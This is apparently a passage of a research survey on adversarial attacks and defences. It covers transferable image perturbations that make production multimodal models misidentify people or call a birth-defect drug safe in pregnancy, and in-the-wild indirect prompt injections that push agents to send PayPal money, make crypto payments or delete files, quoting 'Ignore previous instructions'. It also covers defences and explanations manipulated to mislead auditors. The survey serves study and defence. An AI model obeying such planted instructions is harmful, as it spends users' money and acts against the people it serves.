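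The researchers tested six production models: GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Llama 4 Maverick. They used a technique from 2016, designing the altered pictures to fool several public CLIP models at once and relying on the attack to transfer to the production models. In most tests they changed each pixel's colour values by at most 8/255 of the full range.

The largest test of misidentification used photographs of ten public figures, each altered to resemble each of the other nine, for a total of 90 pictures. GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 refuse to identify people, so the test covered the other four models.

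| Model | Named the person the attackers chose | Failed to name the real person |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.2% | 84.4% |

Stopping a model from recognising someone was much easier than making it name a particular other person, but the second kind of mistake could do more harm. When the researchers altered a screenshot of a news story about a drug arrest, Grok and Qwen identified the man in it as a famous businessman in all five attempts.

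In another test, the researchers altered eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Moon landing, and asked each model five times whether they were real. The share of "fake" answers was 100% for a Gemini image model, 97.5% for Grok, 67.5% for GPT 5.4 and Llama, 47.5% for Qwen and 37.5% for Claude. These results are harder to interpret than those for public figures, because the photographs had in fact been altered. ChatGPT's answer that the Moon landing picture looked altered or synthetic, for example, was accurate but misleading, because a user would take it to mean that the landing never happened.

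The errors can also be dangerous. The researchers altered a picture of an acne medicine that can cause severe birth defects to make models mistake it for a supplement for pregnant women. Five of the six models answered in every attempt that it was safe to take during pregnancy, and only Gemini recognised the medicine. The attack had to change the image by up to 32/255, four times the usual limit, because the models could still read the name on the box after smaller changes.

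To test product advice, the researchers showed the models pictures of a $50 watch and a $440 one. All the models recommended the $440 watch at first, but all switched when the researchers altered the picture of the $50 watch to resemble a Rolex. The researchers also altered a picture of a watch made of candy to resemble an Apple Watch, and ChatGPT Atlas, a browser that can act for its user, recommended it from a page of search results. These tests used only a few pictures each, so they show that the attack is possible but not how often it would work.

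Transfer probably worked better here than on the cars because the altered picture reached the model as a digital file. The attackers didn't have to allow for a printer, a camera or changing distances, and fooling the model once was enough. They could also test a picture in private before posting it.

The attacks have limits too. Zhang and colleagues chose the pictures by hand, and some alterations are visible at high resolution. A long answer can expose the attack, as when Grok praised a pair of worn-out, unbranded shoes as Air Jordans. In the news story example, the attack failed when the researchers asked what the article said about the person, because the models then read the text.

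### Attacks found in use

Zhang and colleagues write that such pictures may appear in real use in the future. The documented attacks of 2026 mostly use plain text. In an indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, an e-mail or a document, and an AI system that reads it may follow the instructions as if they came from its user. This matters most for AI agents, which can send e-mails, run commands or make payments.

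In April 2026, Google and the security company Forcepoint each published evidence of live websites containing instructions aimed at AI systems. Google searched a public archive that adds 2 to 3 billion pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026). Many of the instructions it found were pranks, such as telling the AI to tweet like a bird. Others tried to manipulate search results, steal passwords for software services or delete a user's files. Malicious instructions increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

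Forcepoint's ten examples of prompt injections found in the wild include complete instructions for sending $5,000 through PayPal (*Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, Infosecurity Magazine). In July, the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). The following month, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for this kind of attack.

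These are real attempts, but finding an instruction on a page doesn't show that any agent obeyed it. Google judged most of them unsophisticated and probably the work of individuals. But Forcepoint found the same templates on several websites, which suggests that some attackers share tools. Infobae's *Google escaneó la web buscando trampas para los agentes de IA* (2026) notes that three months is too short to establish a long-term trend, and that the archive leaves out social networks such as Facebook and X.

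Researchers have shown that subtler attacks are possible. The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026) describes how a team from Seoul National University, the University of Illinois and the company Largosoft made agents click "Buy Now" by planting a false product review. The attack worked on tools already in use, including Claude in Chrome and Google's Antigravity, but it was a demonstration with no real victims.

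The evidence from websites supports both sides of the debate about gradients. Attackers use phrases as simple as "Ignore previous instructions", as Apruzzese and colleagues would expect. But they attack AI systems because those systems can now spend money and run commands, which fits Zhang and colleagues' view that new uses of AI create new reasons to attack it.

The searches are also much better at finding crude attacks than subtle ones. Forcepoint looked for pages containing phrases typical of attacks, and a slightly altered product photograph contains none. If sellers were already using such photographs to influence shopping assistants, these searches would not have found them.

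## Do defences against adversarial attack work, and what do they cost?

Most published defences have failed once somebody designed an attack specifically against them. The main exception is adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacked inputs. On the CIFAR-10 image benchmark, it has raised accuracy on attacked images from zero to about 74%, but the resulting models are usually less accurate on unaltered images and take much longer to train.

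### Training on attacked pictures

Goodfellow and colleagues, who introduced the one-step gradient attack, also suggested training on its results. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used the stronger PGD attack instead and wrote the goal as

min over θ of E[ max over δ of ℓ(h_θ(x + δ), y) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where θ stands for the model's weights. The maximum is the same problem that an attacker solves. The minimum is ordinary training, except that it reduces the worst loss near each picture instead of the loss on the picture itself.

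In practice, developers alternate between attacking the network and training it. They take a small batch of training pictures and run a few steps of PGD on each, using the current network. They keep the correct labels, so a picture of a dog that the network now misclassifies as a cat is still labelled "dog". Then they adjust the weights slightly to reduce the loss on the altered pictures. This changes which alterations work best against the network, so they must compute new attacks for the next batch.

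Each PGD step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training with ten steps takes roughly eleven times as long. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a range of 3 to 30 times.

PGD only approximates the maximum, so a better attack might find changes that the training missed. Madry and colleagues found PGD's solutions good enough in practice, and took this as good evidence that developers can immunise neural networks against adversarial examples. "Immunise" was too strong a word, because their network gets only 44% of CIFAR-10 pictures right under attack in the standard test described below.

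### Why other defences looked better than they were

A defence can defeat PGD without making the model robust. For example, a defence might round every pixel to one of a few values before the network receives the picture. A very small change to a pixel usually doesn't change its rounded value, so the gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction in which to change the picture. But a slightly larger change can move a pixel across a rounding boundary and still fool the network. An attacker can find such changes by calculating the gradient as if the rounding did nothing, then testing the altered picture on the system with the rounding in place. If a defence adds random noise instead, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs.

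Athalye, Carlini and Wagner named this problem "obfuscated gradients" in 2018. They found it in seven defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference that year, and their attacks broke six of them completely and one partly. After that, researchers increasingly tested their own defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences whose designers had tried to test them this way, and got past all of them. They concluded that no standard recipe for testing is enough, because an attack has to target whatever makes the particular defence work.

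The same thing happened to diffusion purification, which uses an image generator to clean a picture before the model classifies it. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that a 2025 study showed earlier tests had calculated the gradient through the generator incorrectly and used too few random runs. With both faults corrected, the defence failed, even when it took a majority vote over several cleaned copies. Defences for language models have the same weakness. In 2025, researchers got past twelve recent ones by adapting their attacks, although most of these defences had let almost no attacks through in their original tests.

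### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Designing a new attack for every defence takes time, and two teams may design attacks of different strength. In 2020 Croce and Hein therefore combined four attacks into a standard test, AutoAttack, with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different loss functions. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. The fourth uses no gradients; it tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help the attack. A picture counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail.

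In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues show why the combination matters. They attacked an adversarially trained network on 50 pictures, 46 of which it classified correctly without an attack. One of the PGD versions fooled it on 19 of those 46, and the other fooled it on one of the remaining 27. That left 26 correct, a robust accuracy of 52%, compared with 58% under an ordinary PGD attack. According to Talluri, when Croce and Hein first ran the full test on more than 50 published models, robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one, often by more than 10 percentage points.

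RobustBench is a public leaderboard based on this test. It normally accepts only defences that have useful gradients, involve no randomness and run no optimisation while classifying, because Croce and colleagues think other defences often only make gradient attacks harder. Even so, three defences on the leaderboard from 2019 and 2020 have robust accuracies of 0.28%, 0.26% and 0.00% on CIFAR-10, about the same as an ordinary network.

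AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness, so the leaderboard also accepts results from adaptive attacks. One network, whose defence is to keep only the strongest responses in each layer, had 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack but 7.4% under a longer search. An adaptive attack reduced the accuracy of a different network with the same defence to 0.16%.

### How robust are the best models?

A recent correction changed the top of the leaderboard. MeanSparse is added to a trained network and suppresses small variations in its internal features. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a July survey of 186 robust models, ranks versions of it first for robustness in all four of its tests. The best version on CIFAR-10 has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack. But an attack that approximates the gradient of the added operation reduces the robust accuracy to 73.10%. The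 same network scores 73.71% without MeanSparse, so the apparent gain of 1.6 points was a small loss.

| Test and attack budget | MeanSparse in Bunzel's survey | MeanSparse on RobustBench now | Best model on RobustBench (clean accuracy in brackets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% (93.68%) |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 87.28% | 84.33% | 84.97% (95.54%) |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% (75.22%) |
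| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 62.12% | 58.92% | 59.68% (78.62%) |

CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes instead of ten. The corrections are small compared with the progress. On CIFAR-10, the best robust accuracy is almost 30 percentage points above that of Madry and colleagues' network, but attacks still fool the best model on about a fifth of the pictures it otherwise gets right.

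Some higher figures aren't on these leaderboards. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a set of small patches. On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights on about a billion pictures and reached 71.0% robust accuracy, 11.4 points above the earlier record. They reduced the computation needed by training mostly on small pictures with a one-step attack, then briefly on full-size pictures with three-step attacks. Both teams tested with AutoAttack, and neither model has an unusual component that would obviously hide gradients.

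The highest CIFAR-10 figure calls for more caution. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% from a model with a random element and no adversarial training. The attack averaged over 20 runs at each step to allow for the randomness, but Talluri recommends at least 50 for random defences. RobustBench doesn't admit such defences because many earlier ones failed under better attacks. This one may hold up, but it needs to be tested with an attack designed against its particular mechanism.

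### What does robustness cost in ordinary accuracy?

Suppose a model tells cats from dogs using one strong clue and 100 weak ones. The strong clue is +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, but its sign is wrong 10% of the time. Each weak clue averages +0.233 for cats and −0.233 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. If the weak clues vary independently, their average has a standard deviation of 0.1, so its sign is right 99% of the time. A model trained in the ordinary way therefore relies mostly on the weak clues.

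Now suppose an attacker can change every clue by 0.466. The weak clues for a cat then average −0.233, so a model that uses only those is right 1% of the time. The strong clue keeps its sign, so a model that uses only that clue is right 90% of the time with or without an attack. Adversarial training selects the model that uses the strong clue, which lowers accuracy without an attack by nine points.

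The example simplifies one by Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, who argued in 2019 that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is inherent. That is true in the example, where no rule is both 99% accurate and robust. But people correctly classify both original photographs and slightly altered ones, so a rule that is accurate and robust must exist for photographs. Researchers don't yet know how much data and what kind of network it takes to learn one.

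To measure the cost in practice, Bunzel compared each robust model's clean accuracy with that of models trained in the ordinary way. These are the average losses in percentage points:

| Test | Robust models | Against the best ordinary model | Against the median ordinary model | Against an ordinary model of the same or similar design | Same design only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 98 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
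| CIFAR-10, l2 | 20 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 38 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet | 30 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

A company choosing between the best available models would care about how much accuracy it loses relative to the best ordinary model, but that figure also reflects differences in network design and training data. The last column is closer to the effect of adversarial training itself, though on CIFAR-100 it covers only ten models. Differences in training method still affect that column, because Bunzel took the ordinary models' accuracies from earlier papers and collections of models.

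The averages also include many old models. For the ten most robust models in each test, the loss of clean accuracy against the best ordinary model falls to 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 with the l-infinity budget and 13.1 on ImageNet, but is still 21.2 on CIFAR-100. For one widely used network design, RobustBench lists clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 94.78% with ordinary training and 92.44% with adversarial training, a loss of only 2.3 points. The adversarially trained version has a robust accuracy of 67.31% and used 20 million computer-generated pictures in training.

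Wu and colleagues' experiments suggest that adding generated pictures to the training data considerably reduces the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training. A vision transformer adversarially trained on only the real CIFAR-10 pictures had a clean accuracy of 77.2% and a robust accuracy of 56.9% under PGD. With nine generated pictures for every real one, these rose to 94.4% and 73.8%. This fits Schmidt and colleagues' argument that robust learning needs more data. Vision transformers generally need a lot of data, however, so other designs may gain less.

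Another way to reduce the loss of clean accuracy is to combine an ordinary network with a robust one. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard, one such combination, MixedNUTS, has 83.08% clean accuracy and 41.80% robust accuracy. Compared with the most robust single model, it gains 7.9 points of clean accuracy and loses less than one point of robust accuracy. However, it has to run two large networks for every picture.

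### Randomised smoothing and its guarantee

All these robust accuracies are upper limits, since a better attack may lower them. A certified defence instead comes with a proof that no change up to a given size can alter the model's answer. The best-known method for large networks is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in 2019. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer.

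Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, that noisy copies get the most likely answer with probability p_A, and that no other answer has a probability above p_B. Then no change with an l2 size below

R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

can alter the system's answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve to its left. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two points are 1.28 and −1.28, so

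R = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64.

The proof works because a small change to the picture moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the new cloud largely overlaps the old one. In the worst possible arrangement of the network's answers, moving the cloud by r reduces the leading answer's probability from 0.9 to Φ(1.28 − r/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve to the left of z. With σ = 0.5, the probability falls to 0.75 at r = 0.3 and to 0.5 at r = 0.64, where the second answer could catch up. The proof requires no assumptions about the network, so no attack can get around it, however it is designed.

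The exact value of p_A is unknown, so the system estimates a lower limit from a sample of noisy copies. If all of 1,000 copies get the same answer, p_A is at least 99.3% with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of about 1.23. Because the confidence is below 100%, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. A larger radius requires much more computation. If all of 100,000 copies get the same answer, the radius rises only to about 1.91.

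A radius of 0.64 is also quite small. If the change is spread evenly over all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture, each number can change by about 3 steps out of 255. The standard l-infinity attack can change every number by 8 steps, for a total l2 size of 1.74, so the certificate doesn't cover it. In an ImageNet picture, the same radius allows less than half a step per number. The certificate also doesn't cover a sticker, a rotation or a different camera if these change the pixels by more than the radius. It guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a wrong answer can have a certificate too.

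Developers can increase the radius by adding more noise, but noise hides detail in the picture and usually lowers clean accuracy. Certified methods without randomness also lower accuracy a lot. RobustBench includes one small CIFAR-10 network with a proof that it resists every l-infinity change of 8/255 on 32.24% of pictures. The network withstands AutoAttack on 32.64%, so the proof covers almost every picture on which it is robust, but its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. The software that produces such proofs can also be faulty. Talluri describes a recent test that found bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks.

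### Attacking a superhuman Go program

Go is a board game in which two players place stones and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. It should be a good setting for defending against adversarial attack, because the best programs play far better than any person, the rules are exact, and an attacker can only make legal moves. The programs also learn mainly by playing against themselves, so their training is adversarial from the start.

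In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a leading Go program, running at a superhuman setting. The attacker lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring. The attacker was not good at Go in general, but its trick also worked against other strong Go programs, and a skilled human player could learn it and win without a computer's help.

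Tseng and colleagues tested three defences for the Go program KataGo in 2024. The first, which KataGo's developers had already adopted, was to add positions from the known attack to its training. The second was to alternate, over many rounds, between training an attacker to beat KataGo and training KataGo to resist it. The third was to replace KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the way convolutional networks combine information from nearby points on the board.

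Some of the defended programs resisted the original attack, but when the researchers trained a new attacker against each program, the attacker won most of the games. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring of stones, so the programs had learned to recognise particular examples of the trick, but not that rings can be captured in general. The transformer's failure suggests that the convolutional design wasn't the main cause of the weakness.

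Playing against itself had made KataGo extremely strong against opponents who play well. It helped much less with positions that a good player would never create, which an attacker can create deliberately. Go has an advantage over photographs because researchers can generate as many new games as their computing power allows, but the rounds of attack and defence still didn't cover enough versions of the trick.

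### Do defences work against other kinds of change?

Adversarial training gives some protection against attacks that it didn't include. Wang and colleagues trained their large ImageNet model only against l-infinity attacks, but it also beat the earlier records for such models by about 14 points under l2 attacks and about 13 under l1 attacks, which limit the sum of all the changes. Talluri describes a much harder test of 16 models, with nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could choose the worst one, accuracy was below random guessing. That figure depends heavily on how strong the strongest attacks are, but it shows that a model can do well against one kind of attack and still be vulnerable to others.

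Adversarial training has mixed effects on how well networks handle natural kinds of damage to pictures. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 pictures with heavy artificial fog. An ordinary network got 74.4% right, while three adversarially trained ones got 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Fog lowers the contrast of the whole picture, a large change of a kind the training didn't include. Averaged over many kinds of damage, such as noise and blur, adversarial training helps on CIFAR-10. One adversarially trained model on their leaderboard scores 82.8%, compared with 73.5% for an ordinary network. But on ImageNet, an adversarially trained network scored 36.1% on damaged pictures, while a smaller ordinary one scored 39.5%.

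Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, asked whether larger models and more data help without any special defence. They tested 36 image models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion pictures, with changes that anyone can see. These included coloured geometric patterns laid over the picture, pasted objects, blur and artistic renditions. None of the attacks used the model's gradients. The researchers measured how often a change made a model fail on a picture that it had originally classified correctly. Across the models, the average failure rate roughly followed

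failure rate (%) = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of training pictures).

A tenfold increase in the number of pictures goes with a fall of 3.2 percentage points in the predicted rate. Going from 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures, about 18,000 times as many, lowers the predicted rate from 36% to 23%. A tenfold increase in model size goes with a fall of 13.4 points, about four times as large. The models with more data also tended to be larger, so the two figures partly count the same effect, and a developer who increased only data or only size might gain less.

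The choice of data and training method also matters. The largest version of DINOv2 did best, failing on 10.3% of the pictures. Models trained on about 155 times as much data came close but didn't beat it. Zimmerli and colleagues think DINOv2's carefully selected training pictures are part of the reason. When pictures were covered with one of the geometric patterns, six people still got more than 93% right at every pattern strength, while most of the models often did much worse on the same task, even with a faint pattern.

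When the researchers trained an ordinary image classifier on pictures with these patterns, it learned to handle new arrangements of the shapes but not new colours. As with the Go programs, the defence worked on variations close to its training examples but failed on others that people would consider just as similar.

In some cases adversarial training seems to make a model worse at handling natural variation. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, compared ordinary versions of CLIP with versions that other researchers had further trained on attacked pictures. The two groups did about equally well on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but the further-trained versions did worse on two other sets of photographs. They averaged 31.6% on photographs of objects with a misleading word attached, such as a mug labelled "phone", and 34.2% on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered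 photographs that earlier networks had misclassified but that people get right about 90% of the time.

A possible reason is that the extra training taught the models to ignore small changes in pixels, but a printed word is a large, clear change. Heat maps suggested that the hardened models still focused on the word. The size of the effect is uncertain because Jia and colleagues compared groups of models that weren't matched in size and design. The strongest models overall were versions of SigLIP2, a newer relative of CLIP that had no adversarial training. The researchers think more varied training pictures may explain why these models did best.

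## Do explanations of a model's decisions reveal or repair the problem?

A cow classifier's answers look the same whether it relies on the animal's shape or on the grass behind it. Post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training, are meant to show which of these the model uses. People claim that such explanations let developers find shortcuts such as the grass, help users notice when a model is wrong, and let developers repair the model. Some of these claims could be true and others false. For example, a heat map might reveal a shortcut to the engineer who built the model and still be useless to a doctor on a busy ward.

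### How the main tools work

A gradient heat map uses nearly the same calculation as an adversarial attack. If f_c(x) is the network's score for answer c on picture x, the map colours each pixel i by the size of

∂f_c(x) / ∂xᵢ,

which is how fast the score would change if that pixel changed. The raw maps are usually speckled, so researchers have developed variants. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the picture. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one. Guided backpropagation throws away negative signals while working back through the network.

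LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, needs no access to the model's weights. It makes many altered copies of one input, for example by greying out patches of a photograph, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple linear model to those outputs, counting the copies closest to the original more heavily, and presents the linear model's coefficients as the explanation. In the best-known demonstration, the researchers deliberately trained a network on pictures in which the wolves had snow behind them, and LIME showed that the network was recognising wolves by the snow.

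SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, divides a model's output among its features using a rule from game theory, the Shapley value. The rule adds the features one at a time in every possible order, notes how much each one changes the output when it arrives, and averages the changes. Suppose the cow classifier gives a 50% probability of "cow" with no information, 85% if it knows only that the shape looks like a cow's, 95% if it knows only that the background is grass, and 99% if it knows both. Then

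shape: ½ · [(0.85 − 0.50) + (0.99 − 0.95)] = 0.195

background: ½ · [(0.95 − 0.50) + (0.99 − 0.85)] = 0.295.

The two values add up to 0.49, the full rise from 50% to 99%. For a cow on sand, the probability of "cow" is 23%, and the same calculation gives 0.265 for the shape and −0.535 for the background. A developer who saw these values would know that the sand lowered the probability more than the cow's shape raised it.

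Shapley values depend on how a missing feature is represented. An image classifier always needs some background, so to leave the original one out, SHAP software commonly substitutes backgrounds from other images, whether or not they suit the rest of the picture. If half of those backgrounds are grass and half are sand, the cow on grass gets about 0.11 for shape and 0.38 for background. These values and the earlier pair are both correct Shapley values for the same prediction.

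Sparse autoencoders split up a network's internal activity instead of its input. If networks store many features in overlapping directions, as the research on superposition suggests, then single units will respond to several unrelated things and be hard to name. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activity x in one layer as

x̂ = b + Σ fⱼ · nⱼ,

where nⱼ is the direction of feature j, fⱼ is its strength and b is a constant. One common version learns by minimising

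‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ |fⱼ|.

The first term keeps the copy accurate, and the second pushes most strengths to zero, so that each input activates few features. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) rewrote the 768 numbers in a layer of CLIP as 49,152 features in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*. Researchers name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most, such as photographs with water in the background.

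### Shortcuts that explanations have exposed

Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language, was reading the questioner's face and couldn't answer when he didn't see it (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024). In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) named a kind of model failure after him. One of their examples was a horse classifier whose heat maps highlighted a photographer's tag in the corner, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures in a public benchmark. The classifier no longer recognised the horse when the tag was removed, and it called a car a horse when the tag was pasted in.

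In a more serious case from the COVID-19 pandemic, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) copied how several teams had built software to detect the disease from X-rays (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*). Those teams took X-rays of infected patients from one source and of uninfected people from another, so anything that differed between the sources also predicted the disease. DeGrave and colleagues used 408 positive images, mostly cropped from scientific publications, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH collection also used in the pneumonia study. Their models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia.

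Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the left and right markers, arrows drawn on published images, and the edges of the picture. The researchers then altered images to test whether such features affected the predictions. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the image that received the marker typical of positive cases, and by much more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Moving the collarbone region to the top of the image, which imitated how the positive patients had been positioned, also raised the predicted odds.

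The swap is better evidence than the heat map because it shows that the marker changes the prediction, while the map shows only where the score is sensitive. The pneumonia study had already given reason to suspect the markers, and the test in Valencia had already shown that something was wrong. But DeGrave and colleagues' networks could also detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both sets of data. A test at another hospital might not expose these clues, or the tube in a patient with a collapsed lung, so there is good reason to look inside a model even when it passes.

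Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data without explaining any model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes "detectives", models that can respond only to one property of an image, such as its sharpness. If a detective can separate the COVID-19 cases from the others, that property is a shortcut in the dataset. COVIDx, a dataset assembled by computer scientists, contained shortcuts based on sharpness and contrast, but three datasets assembled by medical professionals did not. The method covers only properties that someone has built a detective for.

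Sparse autoencoders have helped researchers find faults in text data. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind were training classifiers to detect harmful requests to a chatbot. From an autoencoder's features, they noticed that their harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used one to find that in a dataset for telling AI text from human text, the AI text more often ended in a full stop and the human text in a space. They could have discovered this without the autoencoder, because an ordinary classifier, run over 2.8 million pieces of text, also responded most strongly to punctuation.

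Explanations can't reveal a pure concept shift, because they don't depend on the new correct answers. A perfect explanation of how the Californian income model weighs education and occupation would be just as accurate in Puerto Rico, where the same weights give worse predictions.

### Tests where researchers know the right explanation

A heat map that marks the outline of a bird can look convincing without reflecting what the network has learned, because an edge detector would mark the same outline without any training on birds. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed two checks. One replaces the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroys what it has learned. The other trains a network on random labels, so it has nothing useful to learn. A heat map that depends on what the network has learned should change a lot in both cases.

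*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the explanation methods tested fully passed checks of whether explanations change when the training labels or the network itself are randomized. Many methods still produced sensible-looking maps of a handwritten zero for a network that had learned random labels and could do no better than guess. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, notes that when a method multiplies the gradient by the picture itself, the outline of a bird in the picture stays visible however much of the network is random.

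Passing the sanity checks doesn't show that a saliency method is good. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the checks with pictures that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed, so the checks gave no reason to prefer either. The paper concludes that the checks may be too weak to distinguish between the many available methods.

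Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran a harder and more realistic test in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They built shortcuts into the training data for three tasks: estimating age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and naming dog breeds. The shortcut was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the shortcut to a picture from another class switched the model's answer to the shortcut's class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10% of the time.

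The ideal heat map for a faulty model marks the tag and nothing else. The researchers scored each real map by its visual similarity to this ideal, where above 0.75 is high and 0.2 to 0.4 is weak. These are the scores for dog pictures with a tag:

| Method | Model that relies on the tag | Model that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
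| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods marked the tag when the model relied on it, but they marked it almost as clearly when the model didn't, and the plain gradient marked it more clearly when the model didn't. The methods did better on the hand X-rays, with gaps of 0.09 to 0.21 in the right direction. All of them did poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

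A developer who doesn't suspect a tag may also look only at pictures without one. For three of the four methods, the maps from faulty and normal models did differ on untagged hand X-rays, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39. But a developer has only one model, and so has no normal map to compare with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) criticises these similarity measures and concludes that explanations often do contain information about an unknown shortcut, though frequently in a form that people can't see. If so, software that compares explanations might find shortcuts that a person would miss.

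Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog breed model for use. Those who saw only the predictions gave the faulty model a median of 4. Those who saw an explanation gave it 3, which is more cautious but not a rejection. After a warning about possible shortcuts, only the group using TCAV went lower, to 2. TCAV measures how strongly a model responds to a concept that the user has chosen in advance and illustrated with examples, so the user has to think of the tag before TCAV can test for it.

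### Explanations that somebody has manipulated

LIME and SHAP query the model with artificial cases, many of which don't resemble real ones. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how the owner of a discriminatory model could exploit this. They trained a detector to recognise the artificial cases and used it to switch between two rules. The system judged real people by their race, but used a harmless feature for cases it recognised as artificial. LIME and SHAP could then attribute its decisions to the harmless feature. An auditor who can only send queries and read the explanations might approve such a system.

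An adversarial attack can also target the explanation instead of the model's answer. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed in 2019 that a tiny change to a picture could move the region highlighted on the heat map while the network's answer stayed the same.

Adversarial training tends to make explanations easier to read. Tsipras and colleagues, who described the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, also reported that gradient maps from adversarially trained networks follow the visible features of objects, while those from ordinary networks look more like noise. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, used a different kind of explanation, a counterfactual picture. It shows how an image would have to change for the network to give another answer t with the greatest confidence:

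x⁽ᵗ⁾ = the z that maximises p_t(z), with ‖x − z‖₂ ≤ ε.

An attacker solves the same problem. The solution for an ordinary network adds noise that means nothing to a person, but for an adversarially trained network, features of the new class start to appear. This is probably because such a network can't rely on fragile patterns that people don't notice.

A model with a readable explanation can still rely on a shortcut. An adversarially trained network can rely on grass as much as any other network can, because grass is a large, plain feature that no change of 8/255 per pixel can remove. Its heat map would probably show the grass more clearly, which would help someone looking for it.

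### Do explanations help users catch errors?

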